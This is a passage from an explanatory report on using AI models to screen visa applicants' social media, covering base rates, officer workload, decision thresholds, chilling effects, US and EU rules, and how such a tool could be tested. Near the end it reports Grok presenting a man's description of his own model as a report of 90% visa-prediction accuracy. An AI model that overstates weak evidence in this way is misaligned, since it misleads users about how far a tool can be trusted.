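Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since the pathologists changed 38 correct answers after making their own estimates. In screening, officers would first see the posts and their context without the model's label or explanation. But officers who know they review only flagged accounts can infer the label, so an agency would have to mix in accounts that the model hadn't flagged.

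Mixing in such accounts would also let the agency measure how often officers cleared harmless ones, if it already knew that some were harmless. It could include harmless accounts that the model is known to misread, to test officers on the hardest cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how well a system performs. For a tool that looks for planned violence, that would mean telling officers that nearly all its flags are wrong.

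### How much work would the flags create?

No official source seems to state how many minutes an officer spends on a visa application. The published times are for applicants. The State Department (2022) estimates that the online visa form takes 90 minutes to complete, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection estimates 22 minutes for an ESTA application.

The student protest case gives a rough idea of how long it takes to review one person. Peter Hatch of ICE testified that a small number of analysts would have needed six months to review about 5,000 names. If "a small number" means five people working 125 days each, each would have reviewed eight names a day, or about one an hour. The table uses that hourly rate and assumes an officer works 1,800 hours a year. The last column shows how long each review could last if the agency had only 50 officers.

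| Scenario | Flags a year | Officers needed at one hour per flag | Time per flag with 50 officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned violence, 10 million applicants, 99% specificity | 100,000 | 56 | 54 minutes |
| Planned violence, 29.2 million applications, 99% specificity | 292,000 | 162 | 18 minutes |
| Hostile opinion, 10 million applicants, 99% specificity | 545,000 | 303 | 10 minutes |
| Hostile opinion, 10 million applicants, 90% specificity | 1.4 million | 778 | 4 minutes |

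Careful review would be feasible in the first scenario because it would take 56 officers, and the United States sent more than 400 additional consular officers abroad to handle visas for the 2026 World Cup. In the last scenario, each officer would have four minutes to decide whether a person's posts, perhaps thousands of them in another language, showed hostility to America. Officers would have little choice but to rely on the model's summary. Mixing in an equal number of unflagged accounts would cut the time to two minutes.

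Consulates are already under pressure. After a policy change in June 2017, the State Department told them to limit each officer's daily interviews to improve decisions, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. More recently, expanded vetting and staff cuts have reduced appointments and lengthened waits at some busy consulates, the Daily Herald reports. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told lawmakers that the government was considering double shifts for consular officers and using AI to process visas faster, according to Reuters' *US may bolster consular services* (2025).

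Being wrongly flagged can hurt applicants even if an officer eventually clears them. According to the Congressional Research Service, consular officers who need more information must formally refuse the visa, rather than put the application on hold, while "administrative processing" continues. The time this takes varies from case to case, so a student could be cleared and still miss the start of term.

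## What error rate would be acceptable for a visa decision?

The acceptable rate depends on what officials do to the people a tool flags. A tool that wrongly flags one harmless applicant in 100 might be good enough to choose people for an extra interview, yet far too inaccurate to justify detaining anyone. Many critics think no error rate is acceptable when officials are looking for lawful opinions, because even a correct flag would penalise someone for speech.

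### When is it worth refusing a flagged applicant?

Let p be the probability that a flagged applicant is dangerous, C the harm of refusing a harmless person and M the harm of admitting a dangerous one. The expected harm of refusing is (1 − p)C, and the expected harm of admitting is pM. Refusal does less harm if pM > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + M).

If a missed threat is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, an officer should refuse anyone whose probability of being dangerous exceeds 1%.

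Among 10 million applicants, the tool with a specificity of 99% produced 90 true flags and about 100,000 false ones. Refusing everyone it flagged would make sense only if each correct refusal prevented more than about 1,100 times as much harm as each wrong refusal caused.

A bombing is worse than 1,100 cancelled holidays, but most attackers do much less damage than the worst ones. The terrorists on the Cato Institute's list since 12 September 2001 killed an average of 0.37 people each. At that average, the policy would wrongly refuse about 3,000 people for each death it prevented. M would rise, perhaps by a lot, if we also counted injuries, public fear and the small chance of another 11 September.

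M should include only the harm that a refusal prevents. If half the refused attackers attacked anyway, in another country or after entering by another route, a missed threat would have to be 2,200 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

### An interview, a refusal or detention

C is much smaller for an interview than for detention, so each action needs its own threshold. The table illustrates the rule with invented points of harm, counting a missed attacker as 100,000. Assuming the tool has a sensitivity of 90%, the last two columns give the highest false positive rate at which acting on every flag would still prevent more harm than it caused.

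| Action | Harm to a harmless person | Act if the chance of danger exceeds | Highest false positive rate, one attacker in 100,000 | Highest false positive rate, five attackers in 29.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra interview | 1 | 0.001% | 90% | 1.5% |
| Refusal | 100 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.015% |
| Revocation with detention | 5,000 | 4.8% | 0.018% | 0.0003% |

If one applicant in 100,000 is an attacker, a flag from a tool with 99% specificity has a 0.09% chance of being correct. That is high enough to justify an interview but slightly too low to justify a refusal. If an officer reviewed the flags and upheld 81 true ones and 5,000 false ones, an upheld flag would have a 1.6% chance of being correct, which would justify a refusal but not detention.

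These conclusions depend heavily on the base rate. With five attackers among 29.2 million applications, about one in 3,600 flags upheld by an officer would be correct. Refusing visas because of these flags would do more harm than good.

The rates in the table also hold only if an interview always exposes an attacker. If interviews exposed only one attacker in ten, the highest acceptable rates for interviews would fall to 9% and 0.15%. Interviews can also do more harm than the table shows, because the delay might make a student miss the start of term.

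Detention is harder to undo. In March 2025, immigration agents arrested Mahmoud Khalil, who had led pro-Palestinian demonstrations, at his university apartment in Manhattan. According to Mokhtari-Dizaii's *AI, Surveillance, and Free Speech*, the agents first cited the revocation of his student visa, then discovered that he was a permanent resident and moved to revoke his green card instead. There is no public evidence that AI selected him, but the case shows that agents can arrest someone before checking basic facts.

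### Who decides what the harms are worth?

Statistics can't determine C or M. A panel that studied lie detectors for the US government faced the same difficulty and concluded, in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), that the choice rests on value judgements, which elected officials or people they appoint are best placed to make.

Officers may set M and C without noticing. An officer who admits a future attacker could face an inquiry and national news coverage, while one who refuses a harmless student will probably never hear about it. The ratio of M to C is therefore much larger for the officer's career than for the public.

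The retired consular officer Ian Hopper writes that "every visa decision is a national security decision with no room for error" (Hopper, in *Are AI Consular Officers Our Future*). This is probably an accurate account of the pressure officers face, but applying it as a rule would mean refusing everyone, because no applicant has a zero chance of being dangerous. Allowing no wrongful refusals would likewise mean admitting everyone. A government that admits some applicants and refuses others has accepted some ratio between the two harms, and it could state that ratio publicly.

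### Harm to people nobody flags

The rule counts harm only to people the tool flags, but screening also affects people who keep quiet to avoid a flag. Suppose 10 million harmless applicants each hold back some opinions, and that this harms each of them a thousandth as much as a refusal would. The total harm would equal that of 10,000 wrongful refusals, twice the 5,000 left after human review in the example above.

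There is good evidence that some people do hold back. In August 2026, Judge Noël Wise ruled for the student newspaper *The Stanford Daily* in a case about deporting noncitizens for their speech. Noncitizens at the paper had quit, refused assignments, withheld articles or asked it to take articles down, according to The Free Speech Center's *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules* (2026). They feared deportation in general, so it isn't clear how much of this was due to social media screening.

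Universities may add to the effect with sensible advice. Boston University's *US Federal Agencies Expand Social Media Screening* tells international students and staff to consider how others could interpret their social media. A cautious student might respond by posting nothing about politics. EFF says American citizens may also stop criticising the government online for fear of harming a friend or relative who holds a visa.

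Screening may deter some people from coming at all. Mokhtari-Dizaii writes that international students contribute more than $40 billion a year to the US economy and that temporary visa holders have earned nearly 180,000 of 585,000 US doctorates since 2010. Those figures show how much the country could lose, but they don't measure how many students screening has deterred. The article cites only one fall in enrolment, 15% between 2019 and 2021, which coincided with the pandemic.

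Screening might also deter attackers, a benefit the rule leaves out. The National Research Council thought lie detector tests could discourage spying even if they caught few spies. Deterrence is probably weaker for social media screening, because an attacker can delete old posts or open a new account. The Council also warned that an imperfect test can create a false sense of security and lead officials to relax other precautions.

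### Can any error rate justify penalising an opinion?

A perfect tool would find all 500,000 applicants with hostile opinions and flag nobody else. Its false positive rate would be zero and p would be 1, so under the rule, a flagged applicant would be refused if M is greater than zero. The decision would then depend entirely on whether admitting a critic counts as a harm.

The US State Department describes a visa as "a privilege granted at the government's discretion, not an entitlement." Many people would agree that a country owes less to a stranger who wants to visit than to somebody who lives there. If officers refuse a visitor because they cannot resolve a doubt, the visitor loses a trip and the public avoids a risk it never agreed to take.

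This is a reasonable argument for making C small when the danger is violence, but it doesn't show that a hostile opinion is harmful. It also leaves out the relatives, employers and universities in the United States that lose something when an officer turns an applicant away.

Civil liberties groups reject the idea of calculating an acceptable error rate. Jameel Jaffer of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the professors in the AAUP case, said that the government may not "imprison or expel people simply because it disapproves of what they have to say" (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Restricts Trump Administration's Ability to Deport Noncitizens for Pro-Palestinian Advocacy*). On this view, a more accurate tool could do more harm because it would find more dissenters.

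The legal argument is strongest for people already in the United States, whose speech the First Amendment protects. Judge Wise struck down parts of the deportation provisions both for restricting speech and for vagueness. Noncitizens had to guess what US foreign policy was at any moment and on any subject, which she called "an incomprehensible standard". Measuring a tool's error rate also requires a clear rule, because nobody can produce reference labels without being able to tell which posts break it.

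Other courts may disagree. The government was still contesting Judge Young's similar decision in the AAUP case on 29 October, when it filed an appeal brief (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Government's Response and Reply*, 2026).

Applicants abroad have much weaker protection. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the US Supreme Court let the government exclude a Belgian Marxist whom American scholars had invited to speak. It held that courts should not question a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason" for such a decision. A refusal can therefore be lawful even if it seems unjust to free speech advocates.

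Officials could instead treat hostile opinions as a warning sign of violence, and the rule would then apply again. But in the earlier example, 545,000 people were flagged for their opinions and at most 100 were planning violence. Refusing them all would make sense only if admitting one attacker were more than 5,400 times as bad as wrongly refusing one applicant.

### May a model sort cases if it never decides them?

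EFF opposes the current programme and says that, at a minimum, "automated tools should never get the final say" in such cases. Under that condition, a model would choose which accounts an officer reads, and the officer would make the decision.

Officers can't read millions of accounts closely, so they need some way to sort cases, and a tested model might do it more consistently than a tired official. Hopper doubts that AI can judge human intent, but he sees room for technical improvements in consular work.

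Sorting can still affect the outcome. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. *When is a decision automated* explains that the level determined how closely officers examined an application, and that the public did not learn of the practice until 2020.

Suppose 2% of applicants from each of two countries have hidden something serious. Officers find 80% of these cases when they look closely and 20% when they look quickly. If the tool sends only the first country's applicants for close examination, the records will show problems in 1.6% of the first country's applications and 0.4% of the second's. A model trained on those records would learn that the first group is four times as risky, although the true rate is 2% in both.

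Besides keeping the decision with an officer, an agency would therefore have to examine a random sample of unflagged applicants as closely as flagged ones and compare what officers find in the two groups.

### Lie detectors, face recognition and medical screening

Lie detector tests for government employees are the closest precedent. The National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test that scores 0.90 at telling liars from truthful people, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, it would also implicate about 1,600 loyal employees, or 200 for every spy caught. Real lie detectors were unlikely to be that accurate.

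The Council also compared two uses of a weaker test, which has a score of 0.80 and catches half of the liars. If half the people tested are lying, 81% of those who fail are liars, but if one in 1,000 is lying, only 0.4% of those who fail are. A tool that reads posts could similarly be useful for investigating someone the police already suspect but nearly useless for screening all travellers.

Security agencies seemed to handle this by setting "friendly" thresholds, so that few employees failed. Such thresholds protect innocent people but miss most spies. The National Research Council called the overall evidence on lie detectors "scanty and scientifically weak". Congress had told the Department of Energy to revamp its testing programme and take the Council's review into account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

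Face recognition and medical screening also produce false alarms, but other evidence can usually settle them.

| Test | What can settle a positive result |
|---|---|
| Face recognition at a border | The traveller's face, passport and fingerprints |
| Medical screening | A different kind of test, such as a biopsy |
| Lie detector screening | An investigation, which may find nothing either way |
| Social media screening for planned violence | Usually nothing conclusive before an attack |

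A fairly high false positive rate can be acceptable when the first result leads only to a better test. If a camera fails to match a traveller with a passport photo, an officer can compare the two within a minute. A doctor who sees a shadow on a scan orders a biopsy before operating.

The same missing context can mislead both the model and an officer who rereads a flagged post, so rereading isn't a better test in this sense. Independent evidence, such as a police record or a weapons purchase, would help much more. Suppose a second check catches 90% of dangerous people, wrongly implicates only 1% of harmless ones and makes errors unrelated to the tool's. It would reduce the 100,000 false flags to 1,000 and keep 81 of the 90 true ones. The chance that a person flagged by both checks is dangerous would then be 7.5%, which is above even the invented threshold for detention.

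### What US rules require of the agencies

The main federal rules on government use of AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo by White House budget director Russell Vought (2025). The memo imposes extra duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. By default, it treats risk assessments of foreigners seeking access to the United States as high-impact, even when a human oversees the decision.

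Before using such a tool, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. It must also assess the tool's effects on privacy and civil rights, and someone who did not help develop the tool must review that assessment. Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide human oversight. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

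The memo sets no maximum error rate, so an agency could meet every requirement and still use a tool whose flags are nearly all wrong. The independent reviewer can be a colleague from the same agency. Agencies can also avoid some or all of the duties in several ways:

- An official can determine that a tool isn't a principal basis for decisions, for example because it only suggests which accounts to read.
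- An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations.
- Small, short pilots are exempt, and so are the intelligence agencies.
- The memo doesn't cover AI that forms part of a "national security system".

The State Department calls every visa decision a national security decision, but its software doesn't automatically fall under the last exemption. The legal definition of a national security system mainly covers intelligence, military and classified systems.

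Agencies must normally publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a tool in a listed category isn't high-impact. Outsiders could learn from these summaries which protections an agency has dropped. But the summaries wouldn't help an individual applicant much, because the memo creates no rights for the public.

### What the European rules require

The EU's AI Act treats many migration tools as high-risk. According to Statewatch's *Annex I*, these include systems that help examine visa applications and systems used "to assess a risk, including a security risk" posed by someone who intends to enter a member state. These rules apply to entry into EU countries, so they wouldn't protect a French student applying for a US visa.

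The Act is stricter about sorting than the US memo. The European Commission's guidance, *Migration, asylum and border control management*, gives the example of a system that flags individual visa applicants for further checks. Such a system is high-risk even if a human makes the final assessment, because the flag influences how officials treat the person.

Simple clerical tools can be exempt, such as those that transcribe interviews or file documents without ranking or omitting any. A tool that condensed 5,000 posts into a page would have to leave most of them out, so it probably wouldn't qualify for the filing exemption. The Commission also says visa risk scoring could fall under the Act's ban on social scoring, but only if it scored someone's social behaviour in general, over time and across different settings.

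High-risk systems will need risk controls, good data, activity logs, documentation, human oversight and a high level of accuracy. These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for migration and border control, according to the European Commission.

Some systems have even longer to comply. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, written before the amendment took effect, lists August 2030 for certain older systems used by public authorities and 31 December 2030 for AI in large EU databases, such as those for border control. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), updated after the amendment, still lists August and December 2030.

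### Notice and appeal

A refused applicant can correct a misreading of a post only if officials disclose which post they relied on. The US Immigration and Nationality Act generally requires written notice of the legal ground for a refusal, except when the ground is criminal or security-related. An applicant whom a tool wrongly flags as a supporter of terrorism could therefore receive less explanation than one refused over a missing document.

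The budget office's memo calls for timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate" and consistent with existing law. Because applicants generally can't challenge a consular officer's decision in court, an internal review may be their only remedy.

Lawsuits against a whole policy have a better chance. On 21 August 2026, Judge Jeannette Vargas set aside the State Department's suspension of immigrant visas for people from 75 countries. She reasoned that Congress had given consular officers "exclusive authority and discretion" to judge eligibility under criteria in the law (Casey, 2026, *Federal judge vacates Trump policy that suspended processing of immigration visas*). The case did not involve AI, but by the same logic a court might object to a policy that required officers to refuse every immigrant whom a tool flagged.

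A useful notice would include the post, the translation the officer read and the meaning the officer took from it. The person who wrote "Down with America" could then show that the post was a reply to the message about the charity. Agencies may object that disclosure would teach attackers how to evade the tool. That is a good reason to keep the threshold and the search terms secret, but a weaker reason to withhold the applicant's own public post.

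### A test the tool would have to pass

Accuracy claims can be very weak evidence. When Hopper asked three chatbots whether AI could replace consular officers, Grok cited a report that a model predicted visa decisions with 90% accuracy. The source was an article in which a man described his own model.

A proper test would start with the false positive rate. If a tool wrongly flags a share f of harmless people, it has a chance of (1 − f)ⁿ of making no mistakes on n harmless histories. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for n gives

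n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f.

If the true error rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, the tool would have at most a 5% chance of judging 30,000 histories without a mistake. A test with no mistakes therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The histories must come from 30,000 different people, because errors cluster in the posts of the same person.

A tool's error rate must be well below the limit for the tool to have a good chance of passing. A larger test that allows a few mistakes gives good tools a better chance without making it easier for bad ones to pass.

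| False flags allowed | Harmless histories needed | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 1 in 50,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% |

The agency must choose one of these rows in advance, because adding histories until the result looked good would give a bad tool several chances to pass.

Error rates differ between languages and dialects, so each language group needs its own test. With ten groups, the tool would have to judge 300,000 histories without a mistake. A tool with a true error rate of 1 in 50,000 in every group would have about a 1 in 400 chance of passing all ten tests, so the larger tests would be better. Detention would require far more evidence of the tool's accuracy than a visa refusal. To show that a tool meets the strictest limit in the table of actions, about 1 in 320,000, an agency would need nearly a million harmless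 histories per group.

If the target is planned violence, an agency could test the tool without labelling every history. At one attacker in 100,000, a random sample of 30,000 applicants would include fewer than one attacker on average, so the agency could presume that they were all harmless and investigate only those the tool flagged. Hostile opinions are much more common, so readers would have to label every history under a written standard. They would also have to know the language and community well and keep the unclear cases in the test. Where possible, they should ask applicants what they meant.

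The test also needs true cases, because a tool that flagged nobody would have a false positive rate of zero. Catching 60 out of 60 would show with 95% confidence that the tool finds at least about 95% of such cases. Finding 60 suitable attackers would be difficult, and the famous ones may appear in the models' training data. An agency could insert realistic threats into harmless histories instead, but that would measure how well the tool finds threats rather than how well it identifies future attackers.

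Officers need testing along with the tool, since they make the final decision. They should judge both flagged and unflagged histories without seeing the model's labels, then judge others with the labels visible. If they refuse more harmless people when they can see the labels, the tool is making their decisions worse.

Real outcomes would provide another check. Hopper describes validation studies in which the State Department examines how earlier visa applications turned out. These studies can reveal mistakes about people who received visas, but they can't show whether a refused applicant would have been harmless. For weak flags, an agency could hide a random half from officers, apply all the usual checks to everyone, and compare what the admitted travellers in the two groups later did. Flags for serious threats should always go to an officer.

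A passing result applies only to the version tested. A new model, prompt, translation program or threshold can change who gets flagged, and so can a war that gives an old slogan a new meaning. The budget office's memo requires agencies to reassess a tool after a significant modification, including a major change in how or where they use it. Each retest needs some histories that the developers haven't seen, because developers who know the old ones can adjust the tool until it passes.
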